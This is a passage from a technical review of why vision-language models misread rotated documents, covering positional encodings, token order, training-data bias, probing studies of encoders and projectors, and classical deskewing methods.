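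Rotations that aren't multiples of 90° cause further problems. Rotated pixels fall between the positions of the new grid, so software has to average neighbouring pixels, which blurs thin strokes. Patch boundaries cut all the letters of an upright line at the same height, but at a tilt of 10° the line drifts by one patch height every 91 pixels, so the same letter is cut in different places along the line. The rotated page also no longer fills its frame. Fitting the whole receipt, tilted by 20°, into an upright image takes about 725 by 916 pixels, of which 42% are blank. A model that limits the number of patches must then shrink the print. Qiu and colleagues considered blank corners a possible source of error in their tests on photographs, so they used only quarter and half turns.

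Rotation certainly changes the patch vectors, but the blur, cut letters and blank corners that appear at angles between quarter turns probably explain only a small part of the errors. If they were the main problem, errors would peak at those angles and disappear at 90°. Errors in reading the sums of money on the receipts roughly follow this pattern, but Nakada and Tanaka found that Gemini still read vendors and dates almost perfectly at the angles in between. Questions about how objects relate also became harder after exact quarter turns, which cause no such damage.

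### Positional encodings

Self-attention doesn't account for the order of the patches, so the encoder relies on positional encoding. In one common design, the encoder learns one vector for each grid position and adds it to the patch at that position before the first layer. In *How Vision Transformers Represent Position*, Mannes, Maturi and colleagues (2026) examined four image classifiers of this kind. They used a second network to break the patch vectors down into 3,840 features and found that about 20 of them carried most of the position information. In the model they studied most closely, nearly all of these features covered a band of one or two adjacent rows or columns. Shuffling these features between patches without changing the image lowered classification accuracy by 24 to 31 points. When the receipt is rotated, the patch with the total receives the vector for column 6, row 21, although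 totals were usually near the bottom of the upright receipts the model was trained on.

The other common design, rotary encoding, adds nothing to the patches. In each attention layer, every patch produces a query vector and a key vector, and the dot product of one patch's query with another's key determines how much information passes between them. Rotary encoding turns pairs of numbers in the query and key by an angle proportional to the patch's position. The usual version for images, which *A Circular Argument* (2025) calls axial, uses some pairs for the column and others for the row. With one pair of each kind, the score is

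$$s = q_x^{\top} R(\omega\,\Delta x)\,k_x + q_y^{\top} R(\omega\,\Delta y)\,k_y$$

Here R is a rotation of the two numbers (not of the picture), ω is a fixed speed, and (Δx, Δy) is the offset between the two patches in columns and rows. Because only the offset enters, moving the whole receipt sideways leaves the score unchanged. Turning it does not. Two digits three columns apart have the offset (3, 0), which a clockwise quarter turn changes to (0, 3):

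$$q_x^{\top} R(3\omega)\,k_x + q_y^{\top} k_y \quad\longrightarrow\quad q_x^{\top} k_x + q_y^{\top} R(3\omega)\,k_y$$

If ω = 0.5 radians, q_x = k_x = (2, 0) and q_y = k_y = (1, 0), the score is 4 cos 1.5 + 1 ≈ 1.28 before the turn and 4 + cos 1.5 ≈ 4.07 after it, even though the queries and keys are the same. Attention exponentiates its scores, so without scaling, the second digit's weight relative to a patch with an unchanged score would grow by a factor of about 16. In a real encoder, the queries and keys would change too, because the patch contents have turned.

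The effect of a small tilt grows with distance. At 10°, the offset (3, 0) becomes about (2.95, 0.52), which is nearly the same, but (40, 0) becomes (39.4, 6.9). A tilted word should therefore remain legible while the link between a label and a distant amount weakens, as happened on the receipts. This is an inference from the formula, and the order in which tokens reach the language model leads to the same prediction.

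The most direct evidence comes from Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (a different group from the one behind Real5-OmniDocBench). They left the pixels in place and changed only the position numbers assigned to the image patches. To imitate a mirror image, they gave each patch in column w of a grid W columns wide the position W − 1 − w. They then checked whether the model gave the same answers to questions about left and right as it did when the picture itself was flipped. For a half turn, they reversed the row and column numbers in both the encoder and the language model, and told the model to answer in terms of the image as displayed. The table gives the percentage of 383 questions on which the two answers agreed. The columns marked "unedited" compare the model's ordinary answer with its answer to the transformed picture.

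| Model | Encoder's positional encoding | Mirror, unedited | Mirror, positions only | Half turn, unedited | Half turn, positions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Rotary | 46.0 | 87.5 | 48.3 | 82.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Rotary | 8.6 | 93.2 | 12.0 | 81.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | Learned and rotary | 6.3 | 89.6 | not tested | not tested |
| InternVL3-2B | Learned | 19.8 | 84.3 | 26.9 | 76.2 |
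| InternVL3-8B | Learned | 8.6 | 93.2 | 9.4 | 84.1 |

Changing the positions alone usually had the same effect on the answer as changing the picture. The reverse test also supported this: when Cui and colleagues flipped the pixels but restored the original positions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B no longer gave the answer it had given for the flipped image on 84% of the questions.

These figures somewhat overstate the effect of the encoded order, because each question had only two possible answers and any disturbance could push the model from one to the other. Shifting the positions by half the grid changed 78% to 84% of the answers that had been right for both the original and the flipped picture. Among column rearrangements other than the mirror, those that reversed the order of the two objects changed 60% to 74% of the answers, while those that preserved it changed 19% to 50%. For random shuffles alone,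 the gap was 19 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model. The answers therefore tend to follow the encoded order, but scrambling the positions also disrupts them. Qwen2.5-VL-3B also favors "left", which it answered for 71% of the questions although it was correct for only 48%.

The contents of the patches matter too, at least for some relations. Cui and colleagues used a second set of photographs, which showed objects on, under or beside each other. They flipped the contents vertically and restored the row positions. Between 18% and 37% of the answers about "on" and "under" then followed the flipped contents, compared with at most 5% of the left–right answers in the horizontal version. An object resting on a table looks different from one beneath it, whatever row it is in. However, the edit also reversed the order of the token rows, so the contents may not account for the whole effect.

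These experiments show that information about direction reaches the model's answer mainly through the encoder's positional encoding, but not that this encoding causes models to misread invoices. A correct answer about left and right should change when the image is mirrored or turned upside down, and the experiments included no quarter turns, tilts, or questions about text.

Santomauro, Portinale and Leonardi (2026), in *Robustness of Similarity-based Positional Encoding Under Rotations*, come closer to testing errors, though only in small image classifiers. They trained pairs of four-layer vision transformers on upright images. The models in each pair differed only in their positional encoding. One used the learned table, and the other used an encoding computed from the similarities between patches. On pictures of arrows turned by 25°, the model with the similarity-based encoding classified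 the direction correctly 82.5% of the time, compared with 33.5% for the model with the learned table. The choice of encoding can therefore make a large difference at small angles. At larger angles, the learned table did better on two of the four datasets, by 9 points on clothing turned by 30° and by 6 points on simple shapes turned by 45°.

The paper also proves that its encoding changes only a little under small rotations, but the proof rotates the patch vectors, whereas rotating an image moves the patches and changes their contents. The result also can't explain the encoding's advantage over a learned table, which doesn't change with the image at all, so the accuracy figures are better evidence than the theorem.

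Removing position information doesn't solve the problem. When Cui and colleagues erased the column information, accuracy at telling left from right fell to 48–50%. Mannes (2026), in *Positional Encodings Anchor Spatial Structure in Vision Transformers*, found that classifiers trained without positional encodings were also much more fragile under heavy image compression.

### Reading order

After the encoder, the patch tokens enter the language model one row at a time, from left to right and top to bottom. According to *Spatial Reasoning is Not a Free Lunch* (2026), most models also number the tokens in this single sequence, so two patches that touch vertically can be far apart in the numbering. The token order roughly matches the order of the text on an upright page, but not on a tilted one.

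Suppose a page 1,000 pixels wide has lines of print 30 pixels apart, each with a label at the left edge and an amount at the right. At a tilt of 10°, the right end of a line is 1,000 × sin 10° ≈ 174 pixels lower than the left end, or about six lines. With 16-pixel patches, that is 11 rows of patches, so roughly 700 tokens, most of them from other lines, separate a label from its amount, compared with about 60 on the upright page. Even a 2° tilt lowers the right end by 35 pixels, slightly more than one line, which is enough to bring each label level with the amount from the line above.

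Token order would explain the scattered rows in Gemini's transcriptions of receipts, and research on the internals of language models makes this explanation more plausible. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) finds that in the LLaVA and InternVL3.5 models it examined, position was hard to recover from the tokens entering the language model but much easier to recover after several of its layers. The four corners of the image remained clearly marked and seem to help the language model work out where each row of patches ends. On a tilted page, however, the rows of patches don't line up with the rows of print.

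Token order can't be the whole explanation, though. If it were, a tilt of 2° would already cause errors, and 25° would be hopeless because the end of the line would be 423 pixels lower, or 14 lines. In Biswas and Talukdar's experiment, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Sonnet still extracted names correctly at about 25°. The test was lenient, because a name probably stands close to its label. At a distance of 100 pixels, the drop at 25° is 42 pixels, or about a line and a half. That is still more than one line, so the models must have been using information about position that does not depend on token order.

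Cui and colleagues tested whether token order matters by rearranging the tokens as if the image's columns were mirrored, without changing the encoder or the tokens' position numbers. In the two Qwen2.5-VL models, this changed only 2% to 3% of the answers about left and right, fewer than when they reversed the order of the rows, which should not affect left and right. Reversing the rows changed 17% to 19% of the answers about above and below. But listing the tokens column by column, which does not swap up and down, also changed 8% to 15% of those answers, so some of the effect came from disrupting the usual order rather than from reversing it. Many systems cut large pages into tiles and encode each tile separately. When the researchers split pictures into two tiles for InternVL3-2B, the language model did make some use of the tiles' order.

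Keeping track of two objects in a question is far easier than keeping track of twenty lines on a receipt. No one seems to have repeated the experiment on documents, where it would matter most. Reading order is therefore only an inferred cause of mismatched labels and amounts, and the changed offsets inside the encoder are an equally plausible one.

### Upright training data

These changes need not cause errors if a model has learned to handle them. Rotated images are presumably rare in training data, because people hold cameras level and turn scans the right way up before publishing them. But nobody appears to have published a direct count of rotated images in a vision-language model's training data, so the size of this bias is unknown.

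*Why my photos look sideways or upside down?* (2017) reports that earlier programs for detecting a photograph's orientation ignored the upside-down case, an indirect sign that such photographs are rare. Some sideways photographs do reach models. A phone usually stores a photograph as the sensor recorded it and adds a tag that tells other software how to turn it. *Which Way Is Up?* (2026), a study of models that reconstruct scenes in three dimensions, found that four of the five models it tested ignored a correct tag and received the photograph sideways. All five received it sideways when the tag was missing or wrong. If the software that prepares training data also ignores tags, the training data contains more sideways photographs than anyone intended, although people who viewed the same files saw them upright.

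In most upright photographs, the ground recedes upwards towards the horizon, so farther objects tend to appear higher in the picture. In the depth questions that Cui and colleagues used, the higher object was the farther one in 85% of cases, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers fitted this rule equally often. Reversing the encoder's row positions, with the pixels untouched, changed 44% of the model's answers on a held-out half of the questions, while reversing the columns changed 20%. The model thus appears to use height in the picture as a clue to distance, which would mislead it in an upside-down photograph. However, the evidence is weaker than these figures suggest, because random shuffles of the rows also drove answers away from the rule, and the pattern did not recur on a second benchmark.

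Comparing familiar and unfamiliar characters also tests the role of training, because the geometry of rotation is the same for every alphabet. Qiu and colleagues showed models two characters and asked whether rotating the first could produce the second. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised 79% of the true rotations in Times New Roman, but only 55% among handwritten characters from 50 scripts, many of them rare. Handwriting explains part of that gap, because Gemini recognised only 37% for handwritten English letters. GPT-5.2 did better on the 50 scripts (70%) than on Times New Roman (53%), though it also answered yes more often when the characters were different. The effect of familiarity is clearer for pictures than for letters. GPT-5.2 recognised 99% of rotated photographs and 85% of rotated sketches, and five of the six models did better on photographs than on sketches.

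Among the models discussed here, only the classifiers of Santomauro and colleagues are known to have been trained entirely on upright images. Their accuracy on printed digits fell from 86% at a 15° rotation to 19% at 90° with the similarity-based encoding, and from 66% to 3% with the learned table. A vision transformer that has seen only upright images can therefore fail badly on rotated ones under either encoding. Attributing the failure to the data would also require testing the same networks after training on rotated images, which the study deliberately left out to isolate the effect of the encoding. The makers of large vision-language models rarely describe their training data in such detail, so upright bias in those models remains an inference, though a well-supported one.

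### Captions that leave out orientation

Training CLIP or SigLIP pushes an image's vector towards its own caption's vector and away from those of other captions. The caption "A dog on a beach" fits a photograph equally well upright or sideways, so recording the angle doesn't help the encoder match images to captions unless the caption mentions it. People seldom write that a photograph is sideways, although nobody seems to have counted how often.

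If these models learn little about orientation from captions, they should be poor at matching a transformed image with a description of what was done to it. Anis and colleagues tested this by altering photographs with changes such as rotation, flipping, blurring and colour shifts, then having five versions of CLIP and SigLIP choose the right description out of 27. The models were correct between 2.8% and 3.6% of the time, below the 3.7% expected from random guessing.

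A second experiment in the same paper seems to contradict this result, but the CLIP models may simply have scored longer captions higher. For an altered photograph, they scored the original caption plus a description of the alteration above the original caption alone at least 98% of the time. The experiment never tested a true description of the alteration against a false one. A third test supports the caption-length explanation. Given the longer caption and a choice between the altered and original photographs, the same models picked the altered one only 41% to 43% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance.

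These tests show that the models can't connect words such as "rotated" with what rotation does to an image. The encoder may still have recorded the angle in a form that the caption model can't match to words. The scores also combine results for rotation with those for many other alterations. The tests didn't compare otherwise identical models trained on captions with and without orientation, so it is an inference that the models fail because captions leave orientation out.

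Captions that don't mention orientation would not by themselves make a model misread a sideways page. If rotated copies were common in training and shared the captions of their upright originals, training would push the encoder to give both the same vector, and the model would recognize the content well but struggle to tell the angle. Because rotated images are rare, training does little to teach the model either to ignore the angle or to report it.

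## Does the vision encoder lose the orientation, or does the language model ignore it?

If the vision encoder loses an image's orientation, fixing the failure means retraining or replacing the encoder. If the encoder keeps the orientation but the language model doesn't use it, fine-tuning the language model or even rewording the question may be enough. The projector between them could also lose the orientation, and it is usually the smallest of the three parts to retrain.

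Most of the experiments below test whether information about the rotation angle is preserved, not whether a sideways 7 can still be recognised as a 7, so they are more relevant to naming a rotation than to reading a rotated page.

### Matching pictures with words

Anis and colleagues had CLIP and SigLIP pick which of 27 descriptions matched a photograph, and both models scored at chance level, which seems to show that they discard orientation. The right description was among their top five choices 15.3% to 18.4% of the time, compared with 18.5% (5/27) for guessing. For most alterations, the models never ranked the right description first. A model that gave every photograph the same description would score 100% on one alteration and 0% on the other 26, so CLIP and SigLIP probably favoured a few descriptions whatever the picture showed.

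Anis and colleagues rotated photographs by 45°, 90°, 180° and 270°, among other alterations, but they give the separate results only in charts. It is also unclear how many rotated photographs they used. Their breakdown of the altered photographs lists 43.6% with colour changes, 41.1% with processing effects such as noise, 7.8% with distortions and 7.5% with changes in clarity. These shares add up to 100% without including rotations and flips.

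A low score can also come from the text encoder, which may give "rotated by 90 degrees" and "rotated by 180 degrees" nearly the same vector. Researchers have to examine the image's vector on its own to find out what it contains.

### Reading the angle from the encoder's vectors

The usual tool is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the vectors of a frozen encoder. For each possible angle k, it learns a list of weights w and a constant b, and it picks the angle with the highest score:

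$$\hat{k} = \arg\max_k \left(w_k^{\top} v + b_k\right)$$

Here v is the encoder's vector. The probe can do little more than compute a weighted sum of the numbers in v, so if it predicts the angle well on new images, v must contain the angle in an accessible form.

Qiu and colleagues trained such probes on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from 50 scripts. Each probe received the vectors of a character and its rotated copy, joined end to end, and predicted the rotation from nine angles between 10° and 90°, so random guessing would be right 11.1% of the time. The test set used scripts that were not in the training set.

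| Encoder | Accuracy over all angles | At 50° | At 90° |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 93.3% | 82.4% | 99.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 83.3% | 64.1% | 99.8% |
| CLIP | 83.1% | 68.1% | 99.1% |
| SigLIP | 78.3% | 64.0% | 100.0% |

All four encoders clearly record something about the angle. The near-perfect scores at 90° may overstate how well they do so, because software has to blend neighbouring pixels at the other eight angles but not at 90°, and a probe could detect the blending. All nine rotations were also in the same direction, so the probe never had to distinguish clockwise from counter-clockwise turns, which is where GPT-4o and others did worst on sideways photographs.

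*Why MLLMs Struggle to Determine Object Orientations* (2026) tests and rejects the idea that CLIP-style encoders lose orientation. Its probes, linear regressions that output an angle, recovered the orientation of whole photographs from the encoders of LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and the orientation of a round patch pasted onto a background from the encoders of LLaVA 1.5 and 1.6. The probes were tested on orientations they had not been trained on, which is less demanding than testing them on new pictures, because a rule that works for one photograph may not work for others.

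A probe's accuracy also depends on which layer it reads. In *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems*, Mason, Gjølbye and colleagues (2025) tested every layer of four families of encoder. They showed each encoder two views and trained a small network on the resulting vectors to tell whether the second view was the same object rotated or its mirror image. The objects were block figures, strings of three to six characters, and fruit on a table, with 20,000 pairs for each version of the task. The blocks and fruit were rotated in three dimensions, so the strings are closest to a rotated page. For the strings, all the encoders held the information needed to tell a rotation from a mirror image in their earlier layers, but only CLIP and DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, kept it to the last layer. For fruit and the easier block figures, accuracy peaked in the early or middle layers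 and then fell in most encoders.

This suggests that an encoder can compute the orientation and then partly discard it. A vision-language model that reads only the last layer would miss some of what the middle layers contained, while Qwen3-VL, which takes vectors from three levels, might retain it. None of these studies tested this. Mason and colleagues also found that the single summary vector many encoders produce alongside the patch vectors worked much worse than the average of the patch vectors. Qiu and colleagues used the summary vector for CLIP and DINOv2, so their probes may have underestimated how well both models encode orientation.

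An encoder that scores low on this test may still retain the orientation. Mason and colleagues also tested a masked autoencoder, an encoder trained to fill in hidden parts of pictures, and it failed at every layer. But an encoder can hardly restore the missing half of a cup without some information about which way the cup points. Averaging the patch vectors, or asking about mirror images, may have hidden that information. Training on mirrored copies also complicates the results. Google trained its supervised vision transformer, the weakest of the four families, to give a picture and its mirror image the same label, which discourages the distinction that the test measures. But DINOv3's training also included mirrored copies, and it did well.

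### A high similarity with nothing to compare it to

Qiu and colleagues argue that the encoder retains enough information to recognise a rotated character, but the language model fails to use it. They base this partly on the cosine similarity between a character and its rotated copy, which stayed high at small angles.

High similarity shows that an encoder recognises a rotated character only if different characters score lower. All the images were black strokes on white, so their vectors probably have a lot in common whatever the character. Suppose each vector is the sum of a shared part of length 3 and a part of length 1 that depends on the character, all at right angles to one another. The similarity of two unrelated characters is then

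$$\frac{3 \times 3 + 0}{\sqrt{3^2 + 1^2}\,\sqrt{3^2 + 1^2}} = \frac{9}{10} = 0.9$$

Qiu and colleagues report similarities only between a character and its own rotated copy. They did not compare different characters as a control, so the similarities can't support the claim that the encoder is invariant. If an F and a K also scored 0.9, a score of 0.9 between an F and its rotated copy would not be evidence of invariance.

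The similarities and the probes also measure opposite properties, since an encoder with a similarity of exactly 1 at every angle would give the probe no information about the angle. DINOv2's output changed most under rotation and gave the most accurate probe, while SigLIP's changed relatively little and gave the least accurate one. The probes are good evidence that the encoders preserve the angle, but they received only matching pairs, so they never had to decide whether two images showed the same character, as Qiu and colleagues asked the full models to do.

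### Is the second image a rotated copy of the first?

Qiu and colleagues showed models pairs of images from their benchmark, SERGE, and asked whether the second image was a rotated copy of the first. In some pairs, it was a rotated copy of a different image. They rotated characters by 10° to 90° and photographs by 90°, 180° or 270°. The table shows how often each model accepted a true rotation and how often it rejected a different image.

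| Model | Omniglot: rotations accepted | Omniglot: different images rejected | Photographs: rotations accepted | Photographs: different images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 70.2% | 80.9% | 99.0% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.1% | 98.7% | 85.3% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 13.6% | 94.7% | 55.3% | 100% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 13.5% | 99.8% | 29.2% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 2.0% | 99.5% | 18.8% | 100% |
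| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2.1% | 100% | 0.5% | 100% |

Nine people who answered 60 such questions about characters made no mistakes. The small Qwen models answered "no" to nearly everything, so their accuracy of about 50% is little evidence of what they perceived. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered "no" even for 93% of pairs of identical photographs, so its "no" answers may have little to do with rotation. InternVL3.5-8B tended to answer "yes" on Omniglot, accepting 88% of the rotations but rejecting only 41% of the different characters.

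The models named the objects in the same pairs of photographs almost perfectly, and Qiu and colleagues take the contrast as a sign that models recognise objects without understanding rotation. But both images in every naming pair showed the same kind of object, and one of them was upright, so a model could have named the object from that image alone. The test therefore doesn't show that the models recognised the object in the rotated image.

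Rewording the question is more revealing, because the question doesn't affect the encoder's output. The researchers asked Qwen2.5-VL-32B to choose between the statement that both images showed the same character, with one rotated, and the statement that they showed different characters. For printed letters in Times New Roman, the share of rotations it accepted rose from 6% to 81%, and it still rejected every different letter. The patch tokens were the same under both wordings, so they must have contained enough information to recognise most of the rotated letters. On Omniglot, the new wording mostly shifted the model's bias from "different" to "same". It accepted 89% of the rotations, up from 13%, but rejected only 39% of the different characters, down from 95%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about the same with either wording.

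Solved examples had a similar effect on some models. After seeing one rotated pair and one unrelated pair, GPT-5.2 accepted 85% of rotated characters in the Malayalam script, up from 34%, and its rejection rate for different characters fell only from 94% to 91%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B still accepted none, and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted slightly fewer than before.

To isolate the language model, Qiu and colleagues tested Idefics2, an older open model that they describe as using a frozen SigLIP encoder. It reached only 54% on Omniglot, and since SigLIP's similarities were high, they attribute the failure to the language model. The missing control matters most here, because on most of the scripts they list, Idefics2 accepted nearly every pair, including pairs of different characters. In Tengwar, it accepted 99% of the rotations and all of the different characters. If SigLIP gives different characters nearly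 the same vector, that could explain these answers, and the fault would lie in the encoder.

Their best evidence comes from fine-tuning. They froze the encoder of Qwen2.5-VL-7B and trained only the language model, on 3,729 sketches with descriptions such as "The image shows a sketch of a dog." The training data included no rotated images or questions about rotation. On new sketches, the share of rotated copies the model accepted as matching the original rose from 13% to 82%, and it still rejected every different sketch. The encoder had not changed, so its output must already have contained enough information to match most rotated sketches with their originals.

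It is less clear whether the model learned anything about geometry. The sketches showed only seven kinds of object, and a model that has learned to name them can accept a pair whenever the names match. The model may also have become more likely to answer "yes", as Qwen2.5-VL-32B did when the question changed. Training a second copy on unrelated descriptions would have helped distinguish these explanations. Under any of them, the encoder didn't limit the model's performance on these sketches.

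### Losses in the projector

Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Lack of LVLM Robustness to Fundamental Visual Variations*, place the fault between the encoder and the language model. They varied the position, size, orientation and background of objects in pictures, and one task was to name which of eight directions an arrow points in. They trained linear probes on the vectors before and after the projector. The last column below gives the full models' accuracy on arrows in the middle of the picture, then on arrows nearer the edges.

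| Model | Probe before the projector | Probe after the projector | Model's own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5 | 82.6% | 11.7% | 15.3%, 18.0% |
| LLaVA 1.6 | 91.2% | 20.7% | 17.9%, 20.0% |
| VILA | 96.5% | 13.2% | 16.9%, 17.8% |
| Ovis | 96.5% | 31.8% | 23.8%, 31.1% |
| InternVL | 96.4% | 33.9% | 21.6%, 30.3% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 100% | 98.6% | 27.2%, 35.9% |
| Qwen2-VL | 100% | 100% | 39.4%, 44.1% |

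In the first five models, linear probes can easily read the direction before the projector but struggle to after it, and the models' own answers are about as poor as the second probe's. Fan and colleagues conclude that the projector irrecoverably loses information. The probes don't establish this, because a nonlinear projector can rearrange information into a form that a language model might read but a linear probe can't. LLaVA 1.5's language model gets image information only from the projector's output, yet it answered slightly more questions correctly than the probe on that output. The probe did no better than guessing among eight directions (12.5%), so the model may have used a little information that the probe missed.

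Llama 3.2 and Qwen2-VL are clearer cases, because a simple classifier could read the arrow's direction almost perfectly from the tokens entering the language model, yet the models still got most of the answers wrong. Fan and colleagues attribute Qwen2-VL's result to training its encoder together with the language model. They also blame the practice of joining separately built parts, because each part's errors pass on to the next. But both models also have an encoder, a projector and a language model in sequence, and their projectors lost almost none of the information about direction.

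Fan and colleagues found a second sign of poor alignment between images and text. The projected image tokens lay far from the language model's word vectors, and the words nearest to them were mostly unrelated to the picture. A language model can learn to use vectors that resemble no word, so this finding is less worrying than it looks. Fan and colleagues themselves compare the tokens to soft prompts, which are trained vectors that steer a language model without corresponding to any text.

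Some of the paper's scores may be unreliable. Another of its tables puts LLaVA 1.5 at about 40% on the arrows, more than twice the figures above, and lists the same eight accuracy scores, to one decimal place, for InternVL-Mono and Llama 3.2 11B. However, the large gap for Qwen2-VL appears in both tables.

### Losses in the language model

If a model receives the orientation and still answers wrongly, the language model may have lost the information or failed to use it. *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026) separates these two possibilities by training a linear probe on the vectors from which three models produce their answers. The models compared two views and had to detect a rotation, estimate it roughly or give the exact angle. At many layers the probe was more accurate than the model's answer, even though the model's output layer is also linear and takes the same vectors as input. On rough estimates,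 the largest gaps were 24.7, 23.5 and 40.8 points, on a scale where a probe trained on random labels scored slightly below zero. These gaps come from the probe's best layers, and the probe was trained on this task, but they still show that usable information reached the language model and did not determine its answer. The exact angle was harder to recover than a rough estimate even from the vision encoder, so part of the difficulty may begin there.

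Language models also struggle with orientation when there is no image. In *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026), models read a description of someone turning left or right in steps. Probes recovered the direction and size of each turn but struggled to recover the direction the person ended up facing. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, that information built up over the first 20 layers and faded over the last eight. Fan and colleagues represented pictures as text grids. Six language models could usually name the object in the grid but gave its coordinates correctly at most 5.5% of the time.

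*Readable Yet Unpredictable* reports an extreme failure of this kind. Its benchmark, RotOutBench, contains 342 images of short strings. The model has to read the string as shown, read it after a half turn, or predict from the original image what it will read after a half turn. Qwen2.5-VL-3B read 99.4% of the strings correctly in both positions but made correct predictions for only 0.3%. The best of the nine models at prediction, MiniCPM-V-4.5, got 6.1% right.

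The high reading scores don't show that these models can read upside-down text. The strings consist only of b, q, d, p, 6 and 9, each of which becomes another of the six when turned upside down. An upside-down "bp6" is the same as an upright "9dq". The benchmark needs this property so that its questions have a definite right answer, but it means the models never had to read an upside-down character.

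Typing the strings as text, with no image, gave almost the same result. The six models tested this way predicted between 0.6% and 3.2% of them correctly, so the vision encoder can't be the main cause. Giving the models the general rule, that the order reverses and each character rotates, didn't help. In the published examples, several models reversed the string but didn't rotate the characters, answering "6pb" for "bp6".

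For one model, Qwen3.5-VL-9B, the study also compared the internal vector just before the answer when the model was predicting with the vector in three other situations: reading the turned image, reading it with a prompt that mentioned rotation, and predicting from typed text. The predicting vector was closest to the one for reading with the rotation prompt. *Readable Yet Unpredictable* takes this as a sign that the model partly forms the right result internally. But both situations also involve an image and a prompt about rotation, and the study didn't test an image of an unrelated string with the same prompt. The similarity may therefore have nothing to do with the particular string.

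A second measurement applied the model's output layer to the vectors at each earlier layer, to see which answer they favoured:

$$M(l) = S_l(\text{turned string}) - S_l(\text{original string})$$

S is the score that layer l gives to a string, so a positive M favours the correct prediction. In the late layers M became negative on average, and the correct string did not lead for a stable majority of the examples at any stage. The study describes this as a late return to the original string. However, a model that never computed the turned string could produce the same curve, and the comparison leaves out wrong answers such as "6pb".

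In the third measurement, the model attended less to the image and more to the instructions when it predicted than when it read. The instructions for predicting were also longer, which could account for some of the shift. RotOutBench shows convincingly that these models can't carry out a rotation on request, but reading a page that is already sideways doesn't require predicting how it would look after another turn.

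### What would a causal test need?

The probes make it unlikely that vision encoders generally lose orientation. Researchers have recovered it from CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and the encoders of several vision-language models, using characters, photographs and arrows. In Qwen2-VL and Llama 3.2, it is still present after the projector. The probes don't show that the language model ignores it, because information present in a vector may affect some answers or none. None of these studies probed a document, where the model has to match a label with an amount.

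To find out whether a model uses the angle, researchers would have to change the angle in its internal vectors and leave everything else alone. With a probe that has a single weight vector w, they could remove the corresponding part of each token v:

$$v' = v - \frac{w^{\top} v}{w^{\top} w}\, w$$

The probe would then give the same output for every image. If the model's accuracy on the angle also fell to chance while it still named objects correctly, it must have been using that part of the vector. Removing a random direction of the same size should have much less effect. The angle may be stored in several directions, so the researchers would have to train a new probe after each removal to check that none of it remained. Cui, Yang and colleagues did this kind of intervention for left and right by changing the encoder's position numbers. This altered most of the answers, so language models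 do use at least some of the spatial information they receive.

To compare remedies, researchers could train three copies of one model on the same rotated receipts, updating only the encoder in the first, only the projector in the second and only the language model in the third. The copies would need similar numbers of trainable parameters, and the test would have to use new receipts at angles left out of training. If a copy with a frozen encoder learned to pair labels with amounts at a 20° tilt as well as the copy with the trained encoder, the encoder was already supplying enough information. The sketch experiment comes closest, but it trained only the language model and tested whether a model could match two drawings, which is much easier than reading a tilted receipt.

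## Is it enough to straighten the image first?

Straightening an image before the model reads it works whichever part of the model mishandles rotation. For printed pages, it can restore nearly all of the lost accuracy. In one test on receipts rotated by a quarter or half turn, straightening brought every model to within about two points of its upright score. The main risk is a wrong correction, because a program that mistakes an upright page for a rotated one will turn it and make it harder to read.

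Straightening an image first is a form of canonicalisation, which means estimating how the image was transformed and undoing the transformation. The estimate can come from simple arithmetic on pixels, a small trained network or the vision-language model itself.

### Finding the tilt of a printed page

Hull (1998), in *Document Image Skew Detection*, surveys the classical methods, of which the simplest uses a projection profile. This is a count of the black pixels in each row of the image. On a level page the count is high where a row runs through a line of print and falls to zero in the gap below it. On a tilted page, each row crosses parts of several lines and gaps, so the counts even out. The program looks for the angle that makes them most uneven:

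1. It converts the page to black and white and picks a candidate angle α.
2. For each black pixel, x to the right of the centre and y below it, it calculates the row the pixel would occupy if the page were turned back by α, which is y cos α − x sin α.
3. It rounds that number and adds one to the count for that row, giving a profile p with one entry per row.
4. It scores the profile. One common score, which Hull credits to Postl, adds up the squared differences between neighbouring rows:

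$$C(\alpha) = \sum_j \big(p_\alpha(j+1) - p_\alpha(j)\big)^2$$

5. After trying all the candidates, it takes the angle with the highest score and rotates the image back by that amount.

Suppose a tiny page has eight rows and 48 black pixels in two lines of print. At the correct angle, the profile might be 0, 12, 12, 0, 0, 12, 12, 0, which scores 4 × 12² = 576. At a slightly wrong angle, it might be 3, 9, 9, 3, 3, 9, 9, 3, which scores 4 × 6² = 144. If the tilt spreads the ink evenly, every row holds 6 pixels and the score is 0.

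Trying every tenth of a degree from −15° to 15° takes 301 passes over the page. Hull describes several shortcuts, such as searching coarsely first and then finely around the best angle, or using one point per character instead of every pixel. Bezmaternykh and Nikolaev (2019), in *A Document Skew Detection Method Using Fast Hough Transform*, compute the sums along thousands of slanted lines together. On a page of 1,095 by 894 pixels, this was about 470 times faster than rotating and projecting for each angle. (They give the times as 45 and 21,000 microseconds, which look too short for nearly 4,000 passes over a million pixels; milliseconds would be more plausible.)

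The method is also precise. Bezmaternykh and Nikolaev tested their version on a contest set of 155 pages, each rotated ten times by up to 15°. The average error was 0.086° and the largest was 0.547°. Even with the largest error, one end of a 1,000-pixel line of print would be only 9.5 pixels lower than the other, about a third of the spacing if lines are 30 pixels apart.

### Pages that defeat the profile

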